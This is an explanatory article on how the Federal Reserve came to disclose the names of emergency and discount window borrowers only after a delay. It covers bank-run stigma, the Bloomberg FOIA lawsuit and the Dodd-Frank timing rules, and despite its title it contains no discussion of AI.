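# Delayed public disclosure of emergency central bank lending, and whether it suits AI halts

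## What is emergency central bank lending, and why was it secret?

In emergency lending, a central bank, the public institution that issues a country's money, lends to banks and sometimes other firms when private lenders hold back. A central bank in this role is called a lender of last resort, and it lends to institutions that are sound but short of cash. In the United States, the lender of last resort is the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks that make the loans. For almost a century, the Fed published how much it lent and on what general terms, but usually not who borrowed. That practice ended after the news company Bloomberg challenged it in court and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010.

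### How a sound bank runs out of cash

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and puts most of the money into loans that borrowers repay over years. *A History of the Fed's Discount Window* (Jefferson, 2024), a speech by the Fed's vice chair, distinguishes between two problems this can cause, insolvency and illiquidity. An insolvent bank owes more than its assets are worth. An illiquid bank has assets worth more than it owes but not enough cash to meet today's withdrawals. A short-term loan fixes illiquidity but not insolvency.

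A hypothetical bank shows how illiquidity can turn into insolvency. It has 10 in cash and 90 in good business loans, and it owes depositors 90, so it is solvent by 10. Depositors then ask for 60 in a single day, which is 50 more than the bank has in cash. If it has to sell loans quickly, buyers with no time to inspect them might pay 80 cents on the dollar, so the bank would have to sell loans worth 62.5 to raise the 50. It would then have 27.5 in loans and still owe depositors 30, and the last depositors to withdraw would take the loss.

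In a bank run, many depositors or lenders withdraw their money at once, each trying to get it out before the others. Customers cannot see the state of a bank's finances, so they act on poor signals, and one bank's failure can set off withdrawals at unrelated banks. In October 1907, a failed attempt to manipulate a copper company's shares led to runs on the banks and trust companies linked to the speculators. Banks in New York, Chicago and other large cities stopped sending payments outside their own communities, and a severe but short economic contraction followed. Congress responded with the Federal Reserve Act of 1913.

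A central bank can interrupt the sequence by lending the 50 against the same loans worth 62.5. The bank pledges the loans as collateral, property that the lender may take if the borrower does not repay, so it doesn't have to sell anything at a bad price. It ends the day with 90 in loans against 80 in debts, and its margin of 10 is intact. The collateral is worth more than the loan, and the difference, here a fifth of the collateral's value, is called the "haircut". It protects the central bank (and behind it the taxpayer) if the collateral turns out to be worth less than expected. A central bank can also accept collateral that private lenders would refuse. In 2023, about two-thirds of the collateral behind the Fed's loans to banks was hard to sell, such as consumer and commercial loans (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024, *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis*).

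The classic rule for such lending comes from the nineteenth-century writer Walter Bagehot. *History of Discount Window Stigma* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, gives it as lending freely to illiquid but solvent institutions, against good collateral, at a rate above the normal market rate. The higher rate gives banks a reason to try other lenders first and limits moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because help is available. But as Jefferson concedes, judging the quality of a bank's loans in the middle of a crisis can be extremely hard, and during the Depression of the 1930s many of the banks in distress were insolvent. An outsider who learns that a bank has borrowed from the Fed therefore cannot be sure whether the bank is illiquid or insolvent.

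### The discount window and section 13(3)

The discount window is the Fed's standing facility for short, secured loans to individual banks. Its name comes from the teller's window where a bank's representative once applied in person. Most loans are overnight. Banks use the window in emergencies, but it also helps the Fed steer interest rates, because a bank that can borrow from the Fed at a known rate has little reason to pay much more elsewhere.

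The window took its present form in 2003, when the Fed replaced its older lending programmes for banks with two new ones. Primary credit is for banks in generally sound condition, which do not have to explain why they want the money or show that they have tried other lenders. Banks that do not qualify can apply for secondary credit, which costs half a percentage point more, carries larger haircuts and may bring oversight of how the bank uses the money. *The Fed's Discount Window* (Jefferson, 2024), a companion speech given a day later, says the primary credit rate began as a penalty rate, one percentage point above the Fed's target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed narrowed the gap to half a point in August 2007 and a quarter point in March 2008, then widened it to half a point in 2010. In March 2020 it set the rate equal to the top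 of its target range, which removed most of the penalty, and the rate was still set that way in October 2024.

Firms other than banks cannot use the window, but the Fed can lend to them under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Congress added this power in 1932, when thousands of banks had failed and sound businesses were struggling to borrow. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the original conditions were "unusual and exigent circumstances", the votes of at least five Board members, acceptable collateral, and evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere. The Reserve Banks made only 123 such loans in the following four years, for $1.5 million in all, and then none for some seventy years. The Board revived the power in 2008. According to *Federal Reserve*, Labonte's 2015 report for Congress, it set up six broad lending programmes,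 and borrowers used five of them. It also made loans to protect the creditors of two firms, the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act later barred loans to individual firms outside broadly available programmes and required the Treasury Secretary's prior approval for any new programme.

Three crisis programmes matter for the history of disclosure, and their dates and sizes here come from Weinberg's *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*. The Term Auction Facility, which opened in December 2007, auctioned loans to sound banks for terms longer than overnight and peaked at $493 billion. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility of March 2008 made overnight loans to primary dealers, the banks and securities firms with which the New York Fed trades government securities, and peaked at $130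 billion. The Term Securities Lending Facility, announced the same month, lent those dealers Treasury securities for about a month against collateral that was harder to sell, and peaked at $236 billion. The auction facility was legally a form of discount window lending, while the programmes for dealers needed the emergency power.

### Stigma

Stigma is a bank's reluctance to borrow from the central bank for fear that others will read the loan as a sign of weakness. In *Stigma and the discount window*, the Fed economists Carlson and Rose (2017) attribute it to two conditions. Borrowing at the Fed's discount window has to be more expensive or troublesome than borrowing in the market, so that a bank with a choice would normally go elsewhere. Outsiders also have to lack good current information about banks, so that they look for clues. The fear can then be self-fulfilling, because if sound banks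 stay away, only desperate ones borrow, and a loan really does become evidence of trouble. The fear recedes when everyone can see an innocent reason for borrowing. Banks borrowed widely after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which disrupted the payment system, and after the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern states.

Low borrowing alone does not prove stigma, since banks may not need cash. Armantier and colleagues therefore define a bank's stigma as the highest premium over the discount window's rate that the bank would pay to avoid the window. Researchers cannot observe this maximum directly, but when a bank pays a private lender more than the Fed would have charged, the premium it pays is a lower bound on its stigma.

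The Fed created some of the reluctance itself. In its first years it lent heavily through the discount window, and Liberty Street Economics found no sign of stigma then. But by August 1925, 593 banks, 6 percent of the Fed's members, had been borrowing for a year or more, and several banks failed while they still owed the Fed money. The Fed began to discourage continuous borrowing and to encourage what its officials called a "reluctance to borrow". Accounts differ on how the discount rate compared with market rates in the following decades. The New York Fed's economists put it generally below them from 1914 to 2003, while Jefferson has it above them in the 1950s and below from the 1960s. They agree that when the rate was too low to hold down demand, the Fed used rules and pressure instead. In the 1950s it told banks which purposes were appropriate for borrowing, from 1973 it required them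 to exhaust private sources first, and in the early 1980s it put a surcharge on large banks that borrowed often.

The requirement to try private lenders first was especially damaging because it gave outsiders good reason to infer that a bank borrowing at the window had failed to find money elsewhere. It also meant that a bank short of funds had to reveal its shortage to the private lenders it approached.

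Continental Illinois, the eighth largest bank in the United States, relied on large, short-term deposits from institutions, many of them abroad. Deposit insurance covered only about 15 percent of its deposits. *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?* (Carlson and Rose, 2016) reconstructs the run on the bank from daily records. Rumours that it might fail began around May 7, 1984, and a newswire reported them the next day, together with the bank's denial. Within nine days the bank had lost 30 percent of its funding. It borrowed $3.6 billion from the discount window on May 11, and on May 17 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed all its creditors. The daily figures show that the run then slowed but that funding did not stabilise until a permanent rescue in July, although Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* dates the end of the run to May 17.

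Liberty Street Economics calls the episode a watershed because public knowledge of the loan increased stigma in a way that the Fed's administrative restrictions had not, though it does not measure the increase. The run was under way before the bank took the loan of May 11, so Continental is not an example of disclosure bringing down a sound bank. The episode matters because it led people to associate the window with failing banks. Further lending in the 1980s and early 1990s strengthened that association, as the Fed kept troubled banks supplied with cash while the FDIC looked for merger partners or arranged their closure.

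The 2003 reform was meant to undo this legacy, and it had some effect. Banks borrowed more than before when market rates spiked. But in August 2007, at the start of the financial crisis, the Fed encouraged banks to use the window and few did. The Term Auction Facility was partly a way to get around this reluctance. The Fed announced the date and total of each auction in advance, many banks took part at once, and the money arrived days later, so a bid did not suggest that a bank needed cash immediately. The Fed lent far more through the auctions than through primary credit. Carlson and Rose suspect that primary credit became the fallback for banks too risky for the auctions, which may have made the ordinary window look worse.

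### What the Federal Reserve published before 2010

The main public record was the H.4.1, the Fed's weekly balance sheet report, which normally appears on Thursday afternoons. It includes a balance sheet for each Reserve Bank and one for all twelve together. It showed how much the Fed had lent in total and, before 2020, how much each district had lent. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve website also explained the new programmes, the collateral policies and the interest rates.

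Banks that supported the Fed in Bloomberg's lawsuit stressed that the Board had not disclosed borrowers' identities since the discount window opened in 1914, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Clearing House Association Joins Board of Governors of the Fed. v. Bloomberg* (2010). The Minneapolis Fed's *Disclosing Borrowing Information* (2011) likewise describes confidentiality as the Reserve Banks' historical practice. The fullest list of what the Fed withheld is in the Federal Reserve's *Defendant's Statement of Material Facts Not in Dispute*, which the Board filed in the lawsuit in March 2009. It covers the names of individual borrowers at the window and in the three crisis programmes, the amount, term and rate of each loan, the collateral and its haircut, and any collateral that a Reserve Bank had rejected. The Fed also did not say which banks were eligible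 for primary credit, because a bank's absence from such a list would have exposed its weak condition. The Bear Stearns loan was a partial exception, because the public knew about the loan but not which securities backed it.

In the Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2009), the Board argued that withholding borrowers' names would not have been enough to conceal who they were. If one Reserve Bank reported a very large loan, traders would suspect the few big banks in its district. Those banks might then feel obliged to deny that they were borrowing, and the denials could start more rumours. The Board was defending itself in a lawsuit and relied on declarations by Fed officials, but outsiders could indeed use the weekly district totals to help guess who was borrowing.

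The Fed most feared that market counterparties would learn which banks had borrowed. Counterparties are the banks, funds and large depositors that lend to a bank or trade with it. They can refuse to renew a loan within hours of hearing a borrower's name, and deposit insurance covers little of what they stand to lose. The wider public includes small depositors, whom deposit insurance protects more fully, and taxpayers, who have an interest in knowing whom a public institution supports. The Fed could not inform the public without informing counterparties at the same time.

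Unlike the public, legislators can receive information from an agency in confidence. Congress sent the Board requests for information about the Bear Stearns loan in 2008. The Board's lawyers assembled more than 28,000 pages to answer these requests and about 23 others made under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal agency records to the public unless an exemption applies. Those pages did not include details of the loan's collateral, because those records stayed at the New York Fed. Other bank regulators did not routinely learn who had used the discount window, although they could obtain a bank's borrowing history when they were investigating a possible problem. Within the Board, daily reports that named some of the borrowers went to senior staff on a need-to-know basis. The Board refused to give Bloomberg 231 pages of those reports.

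## How did Bloomberg force the Federal Reserve to name its borrowers?

In the spring of 2008, two Bloomberg reporters used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Federal Reserve Board for details of individual loans. The Fed released them in March 2011, after losing in two courts. The appeals court called the Fed's fears about disclosure plausible but ruled against it because Congress had not written an exemption that covered the records.

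### The requests and the refusal

FOIA favours the requester. It has nine exemptions, and if a requester sues, the agency has to prove that one of them applies. The Second Circuit explained in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010) that a court decides the question without deferring to the agency and resolves doubts in favour of disclosure.

Craig Torres of Bloomberg News sent the Fed the first request on April 7, 2008, asking which securities backed the loan it had made when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns. On May 21 a colleague, Mark Pittman, asked about the collateral for loans from the discount window and the three crisis programmes between April 4 and May 20, according to a court filing in Justia's *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. The appeals court understood Bloomberg to be asking for the borrower's name,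 the amount, the dates and the collateral for each loan.

Bloomberg sued in the federal district court in Manhattan on November 7, 2008, before the Board had formally answered both requests. The Board denied the requests in December. It conceded that it had most of the information, in documents called Remaining Term Reports, which staff in Washington compiled from data from the twelve Reserve Banks. The reports listed each outstanding loan with the borrower's name, the amount, the lending programme and the loan's start and due dates. The Reserve Banks held the details of the collateral, but the Board did not search there, arguing that a request to the Board was not a request to them.

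To withhold the reports, the Board relied on two exemptions. Exemption 5 covers internal government memoranda that someone suing the agency could not obtain through the litigation. Exemption 4 became the centre of the case. Apart from trade secrets, it protects information that meets three conditions:

- the information is commercial or financial;
- the agency obtained it from a "person", a term that includes companies and other organisations but not federal agencies;
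- it is privileged or confidential.

The Board said that publication would harm the banks that had borrowed, and that other banks would then hesitate to borrow, which would hamper the Fed in a crisis. The courts treated the first argument, about harm to businesses, differently from the second, about harm to a government programme.

### Two judges of the same court disagree

In November 2008, Fox News sent the Board two requests for the names of all the banks that had borrowed under any Fed programme from August 2007 to November 2008. The requests were much broader than Bloomberg's, which covered seven weeks of loans. The Board refused in January 2009, and Fox sued in the same Manhattan court.

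Fox's case went to Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who decided first. In *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve*, Hellerstein (2009) ruled largely for the Board, holding that Exemption 4 protected the records in Washington and that the Board did not have to search those of the Reserve Banks. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Fox loses FOIA suit against Federal Reserve* reported at the time that he ruled out the search because Fox had sent its requests only to the Board and the law limits what counts as a Board record.

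On August 24, 2009, Chief Judge Loretta Preska reached the opposite conclusion on very similar facts. In *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (Preska, 2009), she ordered the Board to produce the Remaining Term Reports within five business days and to search the New York Fed for records that counted as the Board's own. It was the first ruling for disclosure in the separate suits that Bloomberg, Fox and the New York Times had brought, according to *Fed must disclose companies that received loans* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

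The government's lawyers later summarised Preska's reasoning to the Supreme Court in *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (Katyal, West and colleagues, 2011). She held that the Reserve Banks had generated everything in the reports except the borrowers' names, so the Board had not obtained the rest from a person. She also held that none of the information was confidential under the test from *National Parks v. Morton*, a 1974 appeals court decision. That test treated information as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. Preska found that release would do neither, and in her view competitive harm had to come from rivals making active use of what they learned.

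That reading left out the harm the Fed feared most, a run on a bank. Preska's definition covered only harm from competitors exploiting a secret, so it did not cover depositors and lenders pulling their money out, even if that ruined the bank.

The Board did not have to meet the five-day deadline. The trial docket in Justia's *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2008) records that on August 28 Preska approved the parties' agreement to suspend the order while the Board sought permission to appeal. The Clearing House Association, a group of large commercial banks, then asked to join the case on the Board's side. It said its members had used the lending programmes on the clear understanding that the Reserve Banks would not reveal their participation. Bloomberg objected that the group had no standing and wanted to add evidence after the judge had ruled. Preska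 let the group join on September 17. The Board appealed on September 30, and the names stayed secret during the appeal.

### How the Second Circuit reasoned

A three-judge panel of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, heard the Bloomberg and Fox cases together and decided both on March 19, 2010, with Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs writing the opinions. By then the Board no longer relied on Exemption 5 and did not contest the order to search the New York Fed, so the only question in the Bloomberg appeal was whether Exemption 4 covered the Remaining Term Reports.

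The first condition gave no trouble. Bloomberg agreed that the information was financial, and Jacobs remarked that this was why Bloomberg wanted it.

The case depended on the second condition, whether the Board had "obtained" the information from a person. Everyone accepted that the borrowing banks were persons, and Jacobs accepted that a loan application contains information obtained from the applicant. But Bloomberg had asked which loans the Reserve Banks actually made, not for the applications. Suppose a bank asks its Reserve Bank for $500 million and gets it. The request comes from the bank, but the record of the loan describes something the Reserve Bank did, and it could not exist until the Reserve Bank had decided to lend. A reader can infer the request from the loan, but the panel did not consider that inference to be information obtained from the bank.

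The Board replied that the Reserve Banks had no real discretion. It argued that if a sound bank with good collateral always gets what it asks for, the loan record only repeats the loan request, and every detail in it comes from the borrower. Jacobs rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the Board's own evidence contradicted the premise, because Fed economist Brian Madigan had described staff who reviewed each request, checked the collateral and entered the loan "if approved". Second, even if approval were automatic, no loan existed until the Reserve Bank granted it. The panel concluded that the government does not obtain information about its own acts from someone outside.

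Earlier decisions partly supported the opposite conclusion. Courts had protected a ratio that an agency calculated from a company's figures, and a government report from which readers could have worked out a company's data. Jacobs distinguished these cases on the ground that the government had collected private information and slightly reprocessed it.

The reasoning is weakest on the names. A bank's identity exists before a Reserve Bank approves a loan, and even Preska had accepted that the names came from the borrowers. Katyal and colleagues pressed this point when they told the Supreme Court that the Second Circuit had erred. They added that the loan terms were so closely tied to the names that the Board should be able to withhold both. On the panel's logic, the answer would be that Bloomberg wanted to know which banks the Fed had lent to, a fact the Fed itself created by lending. That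 answer works for loans, but it would also apply to almost any grant, licence or contract, since those are the government's own acts too.

As a fallback, the Board argued that even if it had not obtained the information from the borrowers, it had obtained it from the Reserve Banks, which were also persons. The panel was unsure whether a Reserve Bank is a person or an agency but left the question open, because the argument failed on the third condition. The competitive-harm test considered only harm to whoever had supplied the information, so if the Reserve Banks were the suppliers, harm to the borrowing banks was irrelevant. The Board had to show harm to the Reserve Banks, and it had not tried to show that they had any competitors.

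The Fed's remaining argument was that disclosure would harm its own work. Two other appeals courts, the First and District of Columbia Circuits, had accepted a "program effectiveness" test, under which an agency may treat information as confidential if secrecy helps it to carry out its legal duties. The Second Circuit refused to adopt the test. The panel reasoned that it would let an agency withhold whatever it thought best, and that courts would seldom overrule the agency because they usually defer to its view of its own mission. Jacobs called the arguments about stigma and the risk to the banking system "plausible, and forcefully made", but said that Congress must set the limits of disclosure. If the Board believed that the country needed such an exemption, he wrote, "it should ask Congress to amend the statute".

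Katyal and colleagues thought this caricatured the test. The test applies only to commercial or financial information obtained from a person, and the agency has to bring evidence of a particular interest and of how disclosure would damage it. They have a point, since a judge can reject poor evidence. In this case, though, the evidence was declarations by Fed officials about what would happen if the Fed did something it had never done, so a judge who accepted the test would have had little to check them against.

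The Second Circuit applied the Bloomberg ruling in *Fox News Network, LLC v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve*, vacating Hellerstein's judgment and sending the case back for him to order disclosure. It agreed with him that not all of the Reserve Banks' lending records belong to the Board. But under the Board's own regulations, some files that the Reserve Banks keep for administrative reasons count as Board records, and the Board had to search those.

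### What the court took from *FOMC v. Merrill*

The panel drew its main objection to the program effectiveness test from an older dispute about delayed disclosure. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) directs the Fed's purchases and sales of government securities. In the 1970s it gave its trading manager in New York a new written directive about once a month and published each one only after the next had replaced it. David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown, asked for the records of two meetings in March 1975 and then sued over the delay policy.

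The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the Committee's two reasons for waiting. Traders who knew the directive would rush to buy or sell before the Fed did, and prices and interest rates might then jump further than the Committee intended. Large investors could also act on the news faster than small ones. Even so, the delay had been getting shorter. It was 90 days from 1967 and 45 days from March 1975, and from May 1976 it lasted only until a few days after the next meeting.

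In *FOMC v. Merrill* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Federal Open Market Committee's broadest claim, that Exemption 5 lets agencies delay the release of internal documents whenever prompt release would undermine their policies. The Court reasoned that such a power would let an agency withhold any memorandum in the name of efficiency or the public interest. The Second Circuit quoted this reasoning and treated the program effectiveness argument as the same claim made under a different exemption.

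But the Supreme Court had also allowed some delay. It read Exemption 5 as giving limited protection to commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract, and it found the directives similar because they worked like an order to a broker. "A slight delay" was lawful if immediate release would significantly harm the government's monetary functions or commercial interests, and the justices sent the case back for evidence on that point. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, writing that FOIA has no option between prompt release and exemption, and that if there was to be one, Congress should create it.

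Judge Gasch of the district court in Washington upheld the month's delay in June 1981, in an opinion that Altmann (1981) circulated to the Committee. Both sides agreed that nobody could tell exactly what prompt publication would do, because the Committee had never tried it. Gasch treated their experts' disagreement as a question of economic theory, which Congress had entrusted to the Committee. He also found that Merrill had not rebutted the claim that the Fed would trade less profitably. He deferred to the Fed far more than the Second Circuit would in 2010, though he limited his holding to the facts before him.

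The Board could not use this argument in the Bloomberg appeal because it had dropped its Exemption 5 claim. The argument would have fit poorly anyway. The Fed is still carrying out a directive that is in force, and the Supreme Court reasoned that the case for protecting contract information ends once the government awards the contract. Bloomberg, however, was asking about loans already made, and the Board was defending a practice of never naming the borrowers. The Board's best reply would have been that stigma outlasts the loan, since a bank deciding whether to borrow will look at what happened to earlier borrowers.

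### The last appeal and the release

On May 3, 2010, the Board and the Clearing House asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case. The Dodd-Frank Act became law on July 21, while that request was pending. It required the Board to publish details of its crisis-programme loans by December 1, 2010, but expressly left pending FOIA suits over loans made before the Act unaffected. The Second Circuit refused the rehearing on August 20. Once the Board had published the required details, only discount window loans remained in dispute.

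The Fed wanted to appeal to the Supreme Court, but Neal Katyal, the acting Solicitor General, whose office controls the government's appeals, directed it not to, according to a Clearing House court filing that Bloomberg cited that October. The banks petitioned the Court without the Fed on October 26. In February 2011 Katyal and colleagues told the justices that the Second Circuit was wrong but that the Court should not take the case, because Dodd-Frank had settled the treatment of all later loans. The Clearing House's *TCH Opposes Bloomberg-Fox FOIA Request* (2011) emphasized the part that helped the banks, which was the government's agreement with them on the merits.

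On March 21, 2011, the Supreme Court declined to hear either the Bloomberg or the Fox case. It gave no reasons, as is usual, according to SCOTUSblog's *Financial crisis case bypassed*. The refusal left the Second Circuit's judgments in place without endorsing them. A Fed spokesman told the New York Times that the Board would fully comply (Appelbaum, 2011, *Supreme Court Denies a Move to Bar the Details*). No court had previously forced the Fed to name discount window borrowers, Business Wire noted.

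On March 31, 2011, the Fed released the records, which ran to thousands of pages according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Bailout records released after writ denial* (2011). By then the loans in Bloomberg's request were almost three years old. The litigation had kept those borrowers' names secret for longer than the roughly two-year delay Congress had just set for new discount window loans, so the release does not show what happens when a central bank names a borrower immediately.

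### Would Bloomberg win today?

The Supreme Court has since removed one of the grounds on which Bloomberg won. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a newspaper wanted to know how much individual grocery stores took in through SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The six-justice majority found no support in the statute's wording for the competitive-harm requirement of *National Parks*. The other three justices would have kept a milder requirement that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

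Banks that borrowed in 2008 would probably meet this definition. They had good reason to keep their loans private, and according to the Clearing House, they relied on the Fed to keep them private too. The dispute about program effectiveness would also matter much less, since an agency no longer has to prove substantial harm to call information confidential. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, mentioned the government's interest in reassuring companies so that they cooperate with federal programs, which is close to what the Fed had argued.

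However, the Supreme Court defined only the word "confidential" in *Argus Leader*. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 still lists "obtained from a person" as a separate requirement, and the Second Circuit had ruled against the Board on that requirement. A court that followed the Second Circuit would still find that the Board had not obtained the loan records from the borrowers.

The Board's fallback argument would be stronger now, because the panel rejected it only because the Reserve Banks had shown no competitive harm, and they would no longer need to show it. A court would have to decide whether a Reserve Bank is a person or part of the government, which the panel left open. Either side could quote Jacobs. He described the loans as actions "taken by the government" in the Bloomberg opinion, but wrote in the Fox opinion that Congress gave the power to lend to the Reserve Banks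 alone and that they do not lend on the Board's behalf. Judge Pierre Leval thought it unnecessary to decide that last point.

Congress has also made it harder for agencies to withhold records under FOIA. Castellano (2022), in *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act*, treats the FOIA Improvement Act as a second major change to the exemption. Since 2016 the Act has required an agency to show that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or that another law forbids release. The Fed would presumably offer the same evidence about stigma that it offered in 2009.

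For any loan made after July 21, 2010, Dodd-Frank keeps the borrower's details confidential under FOIA until a set date, then requires the Fed to publish them. A new request made before that date would therefore fail, however courts read Exemption 4. Four months after the Second Circuit told the Board to take its case to Congress, the Act created the kind of middle ground that Stevens had found missing in 1979.

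## What must the Federal Reserve disclose now, to whom and when?

The Federal Reserve must now name every discount window borrower about two years after the loan, and every borrower from an emergency facility under section 13(3) one year after the facility's authorisation ends. Until then the public sees only totals, unless the Fed's Chair decides to publish sooner. The leaders of two congressional committees may learn the names of emergency borrowers earlier, in confidence. The Dodd-Frank Act added these rules to the Federal Reserve Act, in section 11(s) on publication and section 13(3) on reports to Congress.

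### How Congress and the Fed settled on a delay

Congress addressed its own access to information about emergency lending before the public's. The bank rescue law of October 2008 required the Board to report to congressional committees on its emergency lending since March of that year, a period that included the Bear Stearns loan. If the Fed's Chairman asked in writing for the information to stay confidential, only the committees' chairs and ranking members (the most senior members from the minority party) could see it, under the text reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 5235*.

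The Fed was slower to accept that the public should learn borrowers' names at all. In September 2009, a month after the Fed lost to Bloomberg in the district court, its general counsel, Scott Alvarez, said he was open to naming borrowers after a delay. Congress wrote a delay into law in July 2010. Two months later, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said the delay protected the effectiveness of the Fed's programmes. The Federal Reserve's *Disclosures of Detailed Information on Liquidity Programs and Open Market Operations* likewise describes the law as a way to promote transparency while protecting the programmes' effectiveness and the independence of monetary policy.

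Automatic publication was a large loss for the Fed, which had previously kept borrowers' names secret. But the Fed also gained two years of guaranteed secrecy, whereas the rulings for Bloomberg had set no minimum wait. The public would get the names without having to file a request or sue.

Labonte weighs the risk that publishing banks' names will cause runs and stigma against the benefit of guarding against favouritism and conflicts of interest. A delay serves both aims only if the danger of naming a bank has faded by the time the delay ends and the public can still act on any favouritism then. Section 11(s) calls for disclosure "in a timely manner" but includes no explanation of why Congress chose two years.

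### What the Fed publishes

The text of section 11(s) on the Federal Reserve's website requires four kinds of information about each transaction:

- the name and identifying details of the borrower, participant or counterparty;
- the amount;
- the interest rate or discount that it paid;
- the types and amounts of collateral that it pledged, or of assets that changed hands.

The rule covers section 13(3) facilities, discount window loans made after July 21, 2010, and open market operations with parties other than government bodies. Open market operations are the purchases and sales of securities through which the Fed carries out monetary policy. If a bank pledges its customers' mortgages as collateral, the Fed does not have to publish the homeowners' personal information.

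The list leaves out some of what the Fed withheld from Bloomberg, including the haircut on the collateral and any collateral that a Reserve Bank rejected. It also does not require the Fed to explain why a bank borrowed, which can matter a great deal to a reader. In *Takeaways from the data release of borrowing from the Fed* (2025), Huther, a former Fed economist, examined the 3,525 discount window transactions that the Fed published for the first quarter of 2023. Many banks regularly borrow small sums, such as less than $10,000 for a day, to check that their access works. A bank's name in the data is therefore poor evidence of trouble unless the reader also looks at the amount.

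The Fed publishes lending totals much sooner, in its weekly H.4.1 release. When it opened an emergency facility on Sunday, March 12, 2023, it promised to include the facility's lending in that Thursday's release, according to Bloomberg's *Fed to Publish New Emergency Loan Totals This Week Without Naming Names* (2023).

### When the names come out

The Board publishes the details of each discount window loan and open market operation on the last day of the eighth calendar quarter after the quarter in which the transaction took place.

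If a bank borrowed on March 13, 2023, the first business day after a run caused the Californian lender Silicon Valley Bank to fail, the loan belongs to the first quarter of 2023. The eight-quarter count starts with the next quarter, April to June 2023, and ends with January to March 2025. The loan is therefore due for release on March 31, 2025, two years and 18 days after the bank took it.

The Federal Reserve publishes all loans from the same quarter on the same day, so the wait depends on how early in the quarter the bank borrowed. The wait ranges from 24 months for a loan made on the quarter's last day to a day short of 27 months for one made on its first. For example, a loan made on Friday, March 31, 2023 was due for release on March 31, 2025, but one made the following Monday was not due until June 30. The first release under the rule came on September 28, 2012, the last working day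 of the eighth quarter after the Act took effect.

For emergency facilities under section 13(3), the Board must instead publish the details one year after its termination of the facility's authorisation takes effect. One example is the Bank Term Funding Program, which the Fed created after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It lent to banks and credit unions for up to a year against government securities, which it counted at face value even if their market price had fallen. The Board authorised the program on March 12, 2023, and it made no new loans after March 11, 2024, so the borrowers' names were due on March 11, 2025.

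| Loan | Names due | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Discount window, January 1, 2023 | March 31, 2025 | 27 months less a day |
| Discount window, March 13, 2023 | March 31, 2025 | 24 months and 18 days |
| Discount window, March 31, 2023 | March 31, 2025 | 24 months |
| Discount window, March 11, 2024 | March 31, 2026 | 24 months and 20 days |
| Bank Term Funding Program, March 13, 2023 | March 11, 2025 | 24 months less two days |
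| Bank Term Funding Program, March 11, 2024 | March 11, 2025 | 12 months |

The Fed names a facility's borrowers one year after the facility closes, so the earliest borrowers get the longest delay. A bank that used the programme on March 13, 2023 had almost as long a delay as one that used the discount window that day, while a bank that used the programme on its last day had a delay half as long. In this case the longer delay went to the banks that had more need of secrecy. The earliest borrowers used the programme in the middle of a panic. Much of the borrowing in late 2023, as Huther shows, came when the programme's rate had fallen below the interest that the Fed paid banks on their reserves, so a bank could profit by borrowing from the Fed and leaving the money there.

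The disclosure deadline for facilities does not depend on when borrowers repay. A one-year loan taken on the programme's last day would have come due on the day the Fed had to disclose the borrower's name. Borrowers repaid early, and Huther dates the last repayment to March 6, 2025, a few days before the deadline. If a facility makes longer loans, the Fed could have to disclose borrowers' names while they still owe the money.

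The Fed released the programme's 9,812 transactions in March 2025 to meet a legal deadline, although Huther describes the release as the Fed's choice. The Fed had announced the timing at the start. Reuters' *Fed* (2023) reported on March 13, 2023, that the names would come out a year after the programme ended.

Congress did not explain why the disclosure delay starts at different points for the two kinds of lending, but there is a practical reason. If the Fed names a facility's borrowers while the facility is still open, other firms may stay away, so it makes sense to wait until it closes. The discount window never closes, so a delay that started at its closing would never start. The Fed therefore publishes the names of discount window borrowers while other banks are still deciding whether to use the window.

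### Who can change the date

The Chair may publish earlier than the law requires after determining that disclosure would be in the public interest and would not harm the facility's effectiveness, or the purpose or conduct of the transactions. This resembles the "program effectiveness" test that the Second Circuit refused to adopt four months before the Act. The Board had wanted to use a judgment about effectiveness to keep names secret indefinitely, but under section 11(s) the Chair can use one only to release them sooner. If the Chair does nothing, the Board must still publish the names on the set date.

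Neither the Chair nor the Board can postpone that date, so discount window loans are disclosed after a fixed lag, regardless of conditions at the time. If a new banking panic had broken out in March 2025, the Fed would still have had to publish the loans of early 2023.

The Board has more control over facilities, because it decides when they end. Had it kept the Bank Term Funding Program open for a second year, the borrowers' names would have been due in March 2026, almost three years after the first loans. Section 13(3) requires rules that ensure the Board ends such programmes in "a timely and orderly fashion", but it sets no limit on how long they can last.

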